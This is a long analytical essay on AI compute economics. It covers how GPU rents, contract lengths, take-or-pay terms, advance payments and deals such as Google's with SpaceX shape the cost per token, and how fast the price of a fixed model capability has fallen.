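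Kuo expects demand for TPUs to be concentrated in two companies. He estimates that OpenAI will seek about 12 million over 2028 and 2029 and Anthropic about 14 million, together 79 to 87 percent of the shipments he expects in those years. OpenAI has also committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030 and runs models on AMD's newest systems. OpenAI may want all of this hardware, so the concentration doesn't prove that its demand is being counted twice. As a large buyer, Altman also gains in negotiations if suppliers worry about losing his orders. But if revenue at either OpenAI or Anthropic disappoints, several chipmakers will lose sales at once.

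Efficiency gains can add capacity without new chips. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies output by 1.6 to 2, as much as the world's supply grows in five to seven months. Most large providers probably use it already, so they can't get the same gain again, but other gains may follow. Cheaper tokens also attract new uses, which can take up part of the capacity saved.

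Memory has gone from shortage to glut before. After about two years of shortage, the contract price of an ordinary 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell from a little over $8 in September 2018 to roughly $3 in July 2019. Cloud companies had built up stocks, and they cut their orders just as more supply reached the market. TrendForce's pessimistic case for 2027 is similar, with server makers reducing orders and the whole supply chain running down its inventories.

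In a glut, rents can fall well below user cost, towards running costs, which are about 65 cents per rented hour for Feng and Stiller's server. A drop from $2.40 to that level would be a fall of almost three quarters. Forecasters who allow for much higher rents should therefore also allow for rents lower than the long-run trend in chip prices suggests.

People who doubt that scarcity will raise prices can point to a bet made in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Simon won, because all five were cheaper by 1990 after adjusting for inflation. High prices had encouraged mining companies to find more and manufacturers to use less. However, Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

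Metals may be a poor comparison for computing. A manufacturer can often replace copper with aluminium, but a company that needs to run a large model has few substitutes for advanced chips, and lithography machines limit how fast manufacturers can make more of them. This objection is good for the next few years but weaker over ten, the length of the bet, because that is long enough to build factories. Memory also needs expensive factories and years of planning, yet its price fell by more than 60 percent in ten months.

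### Signs that scarcity is setting the price

Rents alone don't show how much is scarcity and how much is cost, but a few other observations help:

- **An old chip rents for more than the same work should cost on a new one.** Epoch AI's figures give the GB300 about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If Feng and Stiller's server contains H100s, as its price and power use suggest, a new one needs $2.43 to $3.79 per GPU-hour, depending on how fast rents fall. Dividing by 2.3 gives $1.06 to $1.65 for the same work on a GB300. The H100's one-year rent in April 2026 was $2.40, so roughly a third to a half of it may have been scarcity rent. If new servers cost 20 percent more, the range becomes $1.23 to $1.92. An increase as large as the workstation GPU's could explain the whole rent.
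- **Rents rise much faster than hardware prices.** Ornn's B200 rent almost quadrupled between March and October 2026, while the workstation GPU's price rose 21 percent in its latest increase.
- **Customers can't rent at the posted price.** On-demand H100s were in this position from February 2026. SemiAnalysis also heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them.
- **Model companies ration use.** Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.
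- **Sellers choose among customers.** By early 2026 cloud companies could ask for larger advance payments and pick start dates that suited them, whereas in 2025 they had competed to keep their chips busy.

When scarcity eases, sellers start to look for customers again. Unsold servers and shorter delivery times may then appear before contract rents fall.

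## How contract terms change what a rental price means

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) estimates that in July 2026 a GB300 rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. The chip is the same, but the renters take on different obligations. A series of rental prices is therefore a good guide to how rents are moving only if the contract terms behind it stay the same, and those terms changed in 2026.

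### Who rents for how long

SemiAnalysis divides the market into three parts by contract length. Rentals of less than three months include on-demand and spot use, the specialty of companies such as Runpod and Lambda. Contracts of three months to about three years go mostly to start-ups and smaller AI laboratories. Larger buyers' overflow demand also goes to one-year contracts, so SemiAnalysis considers their price the most sensitive sign of a shortage. The big laboratories dominate contracts of four or five years, and a single deal can cover 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips.

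Larger deals account for most of the money spent. A laboratory that rents 24,000 chips for five years at $4.00 per chip-hour pays $4.2 billion. A start-up that rents 64 chips for a month at $6.75 per chip-hour pays about $315,000, so about 13,000 such rentals would equal the laboratory's contract. The larger deals are private, and they often cover the cluster's storage and networking as well.

Lenders add to the preference for long contracts. Their loans typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the hardware's cost, and most require that a company with a strong credit rating first commit to renting it. The neocloud CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent interest on a loan backed by Meta's commitment, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10 percent. An owner can therefore accept a lower rent on a long contract and still be better off. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the capacity to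 a laboratory, so the same chips have two private prices.

Many smaller customers want short contracts, and companies that run models for other businesses generally refuse to commit for more than a year. By July, however, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year terms. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum rent for six years so they can borrow without a long customer contract. In one illustration, the guarantee is $3.68 an hour in the first year and Nvidia takes 40 percent of anything above it, so a neocloud that charges $6.75 keeps $5.52. Such guarantees should increase the supply of short rentals. An owner with a guarantee also has no reason to rent for less than the guaranteed amount, which averages about $2.33 an hour over six years in one Australian deal.

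### What the renter agrees to

Large contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the customer pays for every hour whether or not it uses the chips. A lab that pays $4.00 an hour and uses its chips 80 percent of the time pays $5.00 for each hour of use. An on-demand customer can stop paying when the job ends, which is partly why the hourly price is higher.

Owners may also want money in advance. In spring 2026, customers were agreeing to pay more than 20 percent upfront on contracts of over four years, which SemiAnalysis says had been unusual. By July, some neoclouds were asking for the full value of a one-year contract upfront, enough to pay for the whole cluster before it opened.

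Take a one-year H100 contract at $2.40 an hour, the midpoint for April 2026. The full bill is $21,024 per chip, or $1,752 a month. With 25 percent in advance, the customer pays $5,256 at the start. If the owner spreads the credit evenly over the year, each monthly bill drops to $1,314. The total is unchanged, but the customer pays a quarter of it early and loses the interest. At 10 percent a year:

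**effective price = ($5,256 ÷ 11.37 + $1,314) ÷ 730 = $2.43 per GPU-hour**

Here 730 is the number of hours in a month, and 11.37 is what twelve monthly payments of $1 are worth at the start of the year: (1 − 1.00833⁻¹²) ÷ 0.00833. The result depends on how the owner credits the advance and on the customer's cost of capital, which a venture-funded start-up might put at 30 percent a year.

| One-year contract at $2.40 | Money costs 10% a year | Money costs 30% a year | Money costs 10%, chips in use 80% of the time |
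|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | $2.40 | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| 25% in advance, credited evenly | $2.43 | $2.50 | $3.04 |
| 25% in advance, credited against the last three months | $2.46 | $2.57 | $3.07 |
| 100% in advance | $2.53 | $2.81 | $3.16 |

A 25 percent advance payment adds only 1 to 7 percent to the price, much less than idle hours cost the customer. Its larger effect may be to shut out companies without the cash to pay it and expose the rest to a loss if the provider fails.

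The right to leave early can be worth more than the interest on an advance payment. Suppose the market rent drops from $2.40 to $1.80 an hour three months into a one-year contract. A customer that can't leave early overpays by 60 cents an hour for the remaining nine months, or $3,942 per chip. If it can leave on 90 days' notice, it overpays for only three months, or $1,314. The exit right therefore saves it 30 cents an hour, averaged over the year. But if the owner can also leave early, the customer may lose its chips just when rents rise.

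### How terms distort a trend

A changing mix of contract lengths can move a price index, just as a changing mix of chips can. If 80 percent of GB300 rentals in a sample run for one year and the rest run for six years, the average price is $6.20. If the shares are reversed, the average is $4.55. That 27 percent drop is as large as a typical year's decline in the cost of computation.

The price of a long contract also reflects expected declines in rental prices. A one-year price that starts at $6.75 and falls by 22 percent a year averages about $4.00 over six years, so a six-year price of $4.00 already allows for a steep decline. A forecaster who starts from $4.00 and then subtracts 22 percent a year counts the same decline twice.

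A company's rent in a given month mostly reflects prices it agreed to earlier. For example, a company that rents H100s on one-year contracts and renews a twelfth of them each month would have paid an average of about $1.88 an hour in March 2026, 12 percent less than a year before. This estimate uses SemiAnalysis' price series, with straight lines filling the gaps. Over the same twelve months, the price of a new contract rose by about a fifth. Anyone relying on the company's accounts would have concluded that computing was still getting cheaper.

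Agreed prices don't always hold. In November 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing unnamed sources, reported that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking for 25 to 30 percent more than the agreed price, and in some cases 45 percent more, once AI servers were ready for delivery. One source said that new contracts give only an indicative price. For Feng and Stiller's server, increases of 25 to 45 percent would raise user cost from $2.43 to between $2.93 and $3.34 per GPU-hour. A neocloud that had already promised its customers a fixed rent would have to cover the difference.

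Posted prices can stay the same while chips sell out, and when they change, they move in large steps. Amazon raised its list price for a server with eight H200s by 15 percent in early 2026, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026). In July it raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia servers by 20 percent, Arpu reported. A trend fitted to prices between two such steps would show no change. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of on-demand chips that customers are renting as a better sign of demand than the price.

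Long contracts also take chips off the open market. Suppose customers hold 900 of 1,000 chips on long contracts and the other 100 are open to anyone. If laboratories renew contracts on 20 chips that would otherwise have come free, the open market shrinks from 100 chips to 80. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rent there rises 56 percent, although the total number of chips hasn't changed. If laboratories instead hand back 20 chips, the open market grows to 120 and the rent falls 31 percent.

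SemiAnalysis reported that the laboratories were renewing their H100 and H200 clusters in early 2026. Higher rents then led smaller customers to commit for longer too. The Indian newspaper Mint reported in December that rents had risen 20 to 70 percent in a year and were pushing growing start-ups into three-year contracts. These contracts leave fewer chips for later customers.

### What Google pays SpaceX

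Frontier laboratories may pay a price that is far from any index. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to Google's deal with SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026 and now rents out its data centres. By his account, Google pays $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, a mix of GB200s and GB300s:

**$900 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.21 per GPU-hour**

Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for xAI compute, according to the regulatory filing cited in Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. This works out to $11.46 per GPU-hour. Patel puts the price at roughly twice the spot price. It is 1.7 times the July estimate for a one-year GB300 contract and 2.9 times the estimate for a six-year contract. The fee also covers central processors, memory and other components, but GPU rentals usually include these, so they probably explain little of the difference.

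Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for a rare combination of size, speed and freedom to leave. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) write in *Meta Compute* that they had never seen a deal so large and so short. The contract runs for 33 months, from October 2026 to June 2029, and would total $30.4 billion at the full fee. But either side can end it with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Shah (2026) in *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*, so Google has committed to only about six months, or $5.5 billion.

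A laboratory can afford such a price if it earns enough from each chip. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s, or roughly $24 per GPU-hour at about 480,000 chips per gigawatt. They think SpaceX bases its price on what the chips are worth to the customer instead of adding a margin to its costs. The $24 figure comes from a simulation and depends on customers buying everything the chips produce.

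The contract is weak evidence for what laboratories pay in general. Google described it as a short-term measure while demand for its business product exceeded capacity. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* points out that Google also owned about 5 percent of SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. A large headline figure was therefore useful to both companies.

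### Average cost and the cost of the next GPU-hour

Laboratories pay much less for most of their chips than they would for capacity available at short notice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 million a year per megawatt under their existing agreement, while SpaceX asks $30 to $50 million for capacity it can deliver within months.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips on old contracts at $3.00 an hour and has just rented 20,000 more at $11.00:

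**average cost = (100,000 × $3.00 + 20,000 × $11.00) ÷ 120,000 = $4.33 per GPU-hour**

If all the laboratory's chips are busy, another costs $11.00 an hour, which economists call the marginal cost. If each GPU-hour completes ten tasks and the laboratory charges 80 cents for each, the business is profitable at an average cost of 43 cents per task. But a task that requires another chip costs $1.10, so the laboratory loses 30 cents on it and would do better to raise its price or limit use. If some of its take-or-pay chips are idle, an extra task costs almost nothing. If it could have sublet those chips, the task costs the rent it gave up.

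Average and marginal cost can move in opposite directions. If the short-term price drops from $11.00 to $8.00, the marginal cost of a GPU-hour falls 27 percent. But if half of the laboratory's old contracts expire at the same time and it renews them at $5.00, its average cost rises 8 percent, to $4.67. A forecast therefore has to start from whichever of the two costs fits its question.

| Question | Cost to use |
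|---|---|
| What will a laboratory's computing bill and profit margin be next year? | Average cost, worked out contract by contract |
| Will it raise prices or ration use when demand grows? | Cost of the next GPU-hour |
| What would a newcomer pay to run a similar model? | Current price for the contract length and cluster size it needs |
| What will computation cost once supply has caught up? | User cost of new chips |

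Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on costlier short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the company's share-offering documents. Its longer-term commitments for the last quarter of 2026 were $5.2 billion, excluding leases that had yet to begin. Short-term spending that large raises the average cost of computing considerably.

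### The rent cuts of November 2026

According to Sen, SemiAnalysis reported in late November that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent, from $15.00–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12. Small customers had faced higher prices than Google did, and the cut made the two prices roughly equal.

SpaceX didn't respond to questions about the report, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed part of it on 28 November. He wrote that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He also said that SpaceX's average rent was going up. SpaceX has confirmed that rents are falling for small clusters, but not by how much. Its claim about large clusters is harder to check, and SpaceX has an interest in customers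 believing it.

Reports that Anthropic had returned chips concerned a contract it might not renew. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic would give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. This is 23 percent below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53, but SpaceX's price is an offer for later delivery, while Ornn's is for immediate use. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the report. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* says Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier in the month that the SpaceX agreement wouldn't run past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more.

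Ornn's transaction price for the B300 also dropped 24 percent from mid-October, and its H200 price fell 16 percent, as Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. November's 10 percent decline was the first monthly fall for many B300 and GB300 contracts. SemiAnalysis said weaker demand wasn't the reason, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* (2026). Additional supply may have contributed. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead.

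Brokers also say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Whether subletting is a sign of scarcity, as it was in spring, depends on how the sublet price compares with what the start-up pays. A start-up that pays $3.00 an hour and sublets at $6.00 is profiting from a shortage. If it pays $6.00 and sublets at $4.00, it is limiting a loss, because under a take-or-pay contract it owes the $6.00 anyway. Such a start-up will accept almost any rent, even one well below an owner's user cost, so it can push prices down quickly.

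Short notice periods also make a company's average rent fall faster when market rents drop. If its five-year contracts end at an even rate, 5 percent of them come up for renewal each quarter, so a 30 percent drop in market rents lowers its average rent by only 1.5 percent in the first quarter. If every contract has a 90-day exit, the company can renegotiate all of them in that time and save the full 30 percent.

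Much of SpaceX's rental income is open to renegotiation in this way. In May 2026 its agreements with Anthropic were worth $1.25 billion a month, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). They have since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Google's contract brings the total to about $4 billion. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from the filings that both Anthropic agreements could end by the end of May 2027, because either side can give notice on one from January and on the other from March.

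SpaceX can use the exit too. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, Musk said that the short term was SpaceX's idea and that it might need the chips back if computing became very scarce. In a shortage, the notice period therefore lets SpaceX demand a higher rent. But SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If other suppliers expand too, Anthropic and Google could get a lower rent by threatening to leave.

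## From the price of a GPU-hour to the price of a given capability

Premise 3 is that the cost of a token falls with rental prices. Model firms pay for chips by the hour but charge by the token, so their costs depend on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour as well as on its rent:

**cost per million tokens = rental price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use) × 1,000,000**

Epoch AI estimated that a GB200 running Kimi K2.6 produces about 5,600 tokens a second when requests are 8,000 tokens long. If the chip rents for $4.00 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time, a million tokens cost 28 cents. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the chip produces a fortieth as many tokens a second, so a million tokens cost about $11 at the same rent.

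The share of time in use is a fraction of the hours the customer has rented. The rent already covers the hours when the owner has no customer, so counting those again would overstate the cost.

If rent and throughput rise by the same percentage, the cost per token doesn't change. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. A company that had kept its chips busy half the time could have offset that increase by keeping them busy 69 percent of the time.

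### The same work on two generations of chips

SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark that measures how chips perform when they serve real models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the newest version, which replays 393 programming sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The requests in these sessions are very long and the replies are short. In runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens and the median reply had 413. Most of each request repeats the earlier conversation, so a chip that has stored its results for that part doesn't need to process it again.

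Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 when running the model Qwen3.5. The benchmark uses the total cost of owning and running a chip, so the ratio can differ at market rents. The table below assumes that both chips rent at cost and are busy 70 percent of the time, that a B300 costs twice as much per hour as an H100, and that an H100 produces 500 tokens a second. The B300 then produces 24 times as many.

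| | H100 | B300 | B300, rent doubled | B300, rent and throughput doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price per GPU-hour | $2.40 | $4.80 | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| Tokens per second | 500 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.90 | $0.16 | $0.32 | $0.16 |

Doubling the B300's rent doubles its cost per token unless its throughput also doubles. Even at the doubled rent, tokens cost a sixth as much as on the H100. The two chips would cost the same per token if the B300's rent rose to $57.60 an hour. A company that switched from H100s to B300s during a shortage could therefore pay far less per token even if its hourly rent were much higher.

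Most users probably can't expect a twelvefold gain. In late November 2026 a B200 rented for only 3.2 times as much as an H100. If Blackwell chips had been 24 times as productive for every job and easy to rent, hardly anyone would have paid for an H100 at those prices.

Peak speed also explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a close relative of the B300, has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar before any gain from shorter number formats. The B300 ran Qwen3.5 with 4-bit numbers, while the H100's shortest format is 8 bits. This difference could roughly double the ratio, to about 4.6. Memory differences and software written for the B300 probably account for most of the rest.

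The ratio changes with the model and the number of users. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 could compete with the B200 on performance per dollar when few users shared the chips, but it fell behind at high volumes because it has less memory. Software updates also change the results. After 21 August, improvements to vLLM, a free program for serving models, moved the B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X on the same model. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, static benchmarks quickly become obsolete because software and models change fast.

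### How sellers get more tokens from a chip

Efficiency can improve because the same model becomes cheaper to run or because a model that needs less computation reaches the same quality. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT separate the two by counting active parameters, the ones a model uses to produce a given token.

Batching and lower precision make the same model cheaper to run. Larger batches lower the cost per token, but the chips have to store every user's conversation. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, but in tests by Quilici and colleagues it could hold about twice as many tokens of conversation, roughly 43 million compared with 22 million. This is probably because the parameters take up the same space on both chips, which leaves all the extra memory for users. Shorter number formats also save memory. Appenzeller estimated that going from 16 bits to 4 improves performance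 at least fourfold.

Other methods reduce the number of active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or 3 percent, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, needs far less computation per token, although all the parameters still have to be in memory. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or train it on much more text. In 2024 Appenzeller cited a one-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier.

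Sellers can lose these gains through poor configuration. In one test on MiniMax M3, a setup that divided the stored conversations among groups of chips had only 60 percent of the throughput of a simpler setup. Requests often went to chips that didn't have the stored text, so those chips had to process it again. The lower throughput raises the cost per token as much as a 67 percent increase in rent would.

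A seller that promises quick replies also has a higher cost per token on the same hardware, because it can't use very large batches, which use chips efficiently but make users wait.

### How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

Most sellers don't publish their throughput, so researchers estimate the trend from prices. In the simplest method, they choose a test score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and calculate how fast the lowest price falls per year.

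Appenzeller used this method in 2024 with MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and found that the price of a given score fell about tenfold a year. His longest record was for models that matched GPT-3's score. The price of a score that only GPT-4 could reach when it came out in March 2023 fell by a factor of 62 in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year. He cautioned that developers may have trained some models on the test questions.

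Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and found declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40 times a year. These are the models that set each new low:

| Release date | Model with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
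| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 27 per year, measured from the first and last prices alone. Epoch AI's figure of 40 comes from a fitted line that starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's. Almost all of the drop happened in the first 14 months, and the price barely changed in the next seven.

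The 900-fold rate seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a decline of about 60-fold, or roughly 900-fold per year on the fitted line. No price in the data fell 900-fold in a year. Epoch AI says it's less clear that the fastest declines will persist.

Prices per token can also miss an increase in the number of tokens a model uses. *The Price of Progress*, by the same MIT group, therefore measures the price of running a whole test. It multiplies the tokens each model used by their price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025, and fits this equation:

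**ln(price of running the test) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years**

The coefficient *c* measures how the price changes over time at a constant score. The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets for the main estimates.

| Models included | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) | Programming (SWE-bench Verified) |
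|---|---|---|---|
| Best combinations of score and price | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Best combinations, open models only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | – |
| All models | 3.8 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| All open models | 1.2 | 2.7 | – |

The headline range of five- to tenfold a year summarises the first row and applies to a buyer who always switches to the best offer. The programming estimate rests on only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall. The rate of decline also varies by score. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

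A broader index gives a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks, then ran a quality-adjusted regression like those economists use for microprocessors. Prices per token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The posted prices of individual models fell only 7 percent a year. Almost all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

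Zhu counts every listing equally, including expensive models that few people use, which probably explains part of the gap. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by tokens sold raises the yearly price decline from about 7-fold to about 22-fold. But in his data, even the prices of the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, so the decline may also have slowed.

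Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI still report a fast decline. They estimated in 2026 that the cost of completing a task at a given level had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't settle the disagreement, because his per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* separates the decline in price into shrinking markups, better hardware and better algorithms. Open models sell for close to cost, so their prices should fall only as fast as technology improves. If prices across all models fall faster than that, the paper attributes the difference to shrinking markups on closed models. It then divides the open-model decline by the improvement in hardware to get the part due to better algorithms, which here includes better training and smaller models.

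| Factor by which prices fell each year | Calculation | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 ÷ 0.70, for costs falling 30% a year | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition | All models ÷ open models | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Algorithms | Open models ÷ hardware | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| **Total** | Product of the three | **5.3** | **11.7** |

The hardware figure may be slightly too high. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would make the factor 1.30. Algorithms would then account for a factor of about 3.5 to 3.6 instead of 3.2 to 3.3. With Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 49 percent, algorithms would account for a factor of about 3.1. The conclusion that algorithms contributed roughly a factor of three changes little with the choice of hardware estimate.

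The wide intervals around the open-model estimates are a bigger problem, because carrying them through the calculation gives an algorithmic factor anywhere from about 1.4 to 8. On the science questions, the estimates for all models and for open models are also too close to show that competition had any effect.

The assumptions about markups are uncertain too. Closed models may have improved faster than open ones for technical reasons, and the calculation would attribute that difference to competition. It also attributes to algorithms whatever the other two factors don't explain, including any fall in GPU rental prices beyond the assumed improvement in hardware.

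The distinction matters for forecasts because competition can lower prices only until the markup is gone, as with rents. In their earlier study, Gundlach and colleagues also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. The cost of running models that write long chains of reasoning therefore falls more slowly than an average of the two prices suggests.

The best available score became more expensive to obtain even as the price of a fixed score fell. *The Price of Progress* found that running each benchmark on its record-setting model became 3 to 18 times as expensive per year, because those models were larger and used more tokens. Each trend is based on only five to seven models, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

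### What a rental trend misses

On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, hardware accounts for about 21 percent of the decline in the price of reaching the science score and 15 percent for the mathematics score. Without hardware improvements, the price would still have fallen 3.7-fold a year for science and 8.2-fold for mathematics. If the price of computation had doubled each year, the declines would have been 1.9-fold and 4.1-fold.

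A forecaster who relied on rents would therefore have greatly overestimated the future price of a fixed capability. H100 rents fell about 24 percent a year until October 2025, which compounds to 42 percent over two years. At the rates in the table, the price of a fixed score falls 96 to 99 percent over two years.

The same trend was too optimistic for other buyers. The posted price of an individual model fell only 7 percent a year in Zhu's data, so a company that couldn't switch models saved much less than 24 percent. A company that always used the record-setting model paid more each year to run the same benchmark.

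Rents still affect the price of tokens in any given year. If better algorithms triple output per GPU-hour each year, they cancel a doubling of rents in about seven and a half months. Ornn's B200 rent rose 3.8-fold between early March and 20 October 2026. At the same rate of progress, algorithms would take almost 15 months to cancel that increase, about twice as long as the increase itself took.

### Falling token prices and rising rents in 2026

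In 2026, GPU rents rose while token prices fell. The Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 30 November 2026) compares the two and attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more tokens, but growth in their spending slowed sharply.

Phillips concludes that AI companies charge less than their costs and that the gap is growing. The two price series can't show this without throughput data. Suppose rents rise 60 percent and token prices fall 40 percent. If each chip produces 2.7 times as many tokens (1.6 ÷ 0.6), the seller's margin stays the same. If it produces only 1.6 times as many, the cost per token is unchanged, and a seller that used to charge $1.00 for tokens that cost 50 cents to produce now charges 60 cents.

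Chips did become better suited to serving models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. This measure of capacity includes memory and the connections between chips as well as speed, so it captures improvements that a comparison of peak speeds leaves out.

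List prices don't show the shortage clearly. One-year H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and April 2026, but in Zhu's data the list prices of models already on sale fell 0.3 percent from January to July. Sellers evidently didn't pass the higher rents on through those prices. Zhu's quality-adjusted index rose about 5 percent over the same seven months, though the interval runs from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. The price decline that new models usually bring may have paused.

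The monthly figures for November show a much larger change. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which doesn't name its data source, customers paid for 79 percent more tokens than in October, but the average price per token fell 39 percent, so spending rose only 8 percent. That month, rents at smaller cloud companies rose 4.4 percent for the A100, 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200.

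Technical progress can't explain much of that fall in price. A threefold gain per year is about 10 percent a month. With H100 rents up 6.7 percent, the cost of serving an unchanged set of models would have fallen by only about 3 percent. The rest must have come from lower markups or a change in which models people used.

The average price per token can fall even if no seller changes its prices. Suppose customers can choose between a premium model at $20 per million tokens and a cheap one at $1:

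| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Premium tokens, millions | 40 | 40 |
| Cheap tokens, millions | 60 | 139 |
| Total spending | $860 | $939 |
| Average price per million tokens | $8.60 | $5.25 |

Usage rises 79 percent, the average price falls 39 percent and spending rises 9 percent, almost exactly as in the November figures. Yet both prices are unchanged, and customers use the premium model as much as before.

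At least part of the real decline seems to have happened this way. EconoTimes reports higher use of two inexpensive models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that businesses can now do a lot of work with a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Some sellers probably also cut their prices because of the price war, but these figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

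A forecaster has to separate the causes because they don't last equally long:

| Why the average price falls | Seller's cost per token | How long it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produce more tokens per hour | Falls if rents rise more slowly than throughput | As long as hardware and methods keep improving |
| Sellers reduce their markup | Unchanged | Until the markup is gone |
| Sellers charge less than cost | Unchanged | Until they can't or won't cover the losses |
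| Customers move to cheaper models | Falls, because these models usually need less computation | Until all the suitable work has moved |

For example, a seller with costs of 50 cents can cut its price by 40 percent, from $1.00 to 60 cents, and still make a profit. A second 40 percent cut would bring the price to 36 cents, below cost. Similarly, a customer saves money by moving suitable work to a cheaper model, but can't repeat that saving the following year.

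Some sellers may already charge less than cost. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that model providers with excess capacity have to sell below marginal cost to gain market share. The preprint appeared in March, when on-demand H100s had already sold out, so its account of a buyer's market fits 2025 better than 2026. Excess capacity lowers the marginal cost of a token, so even a very low price may cover it while chips are idle. Once the chips are busy or the company could sublet them, selling at that price becomes a loss.

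## Why frontier inference can cost more while computation gets cheaper

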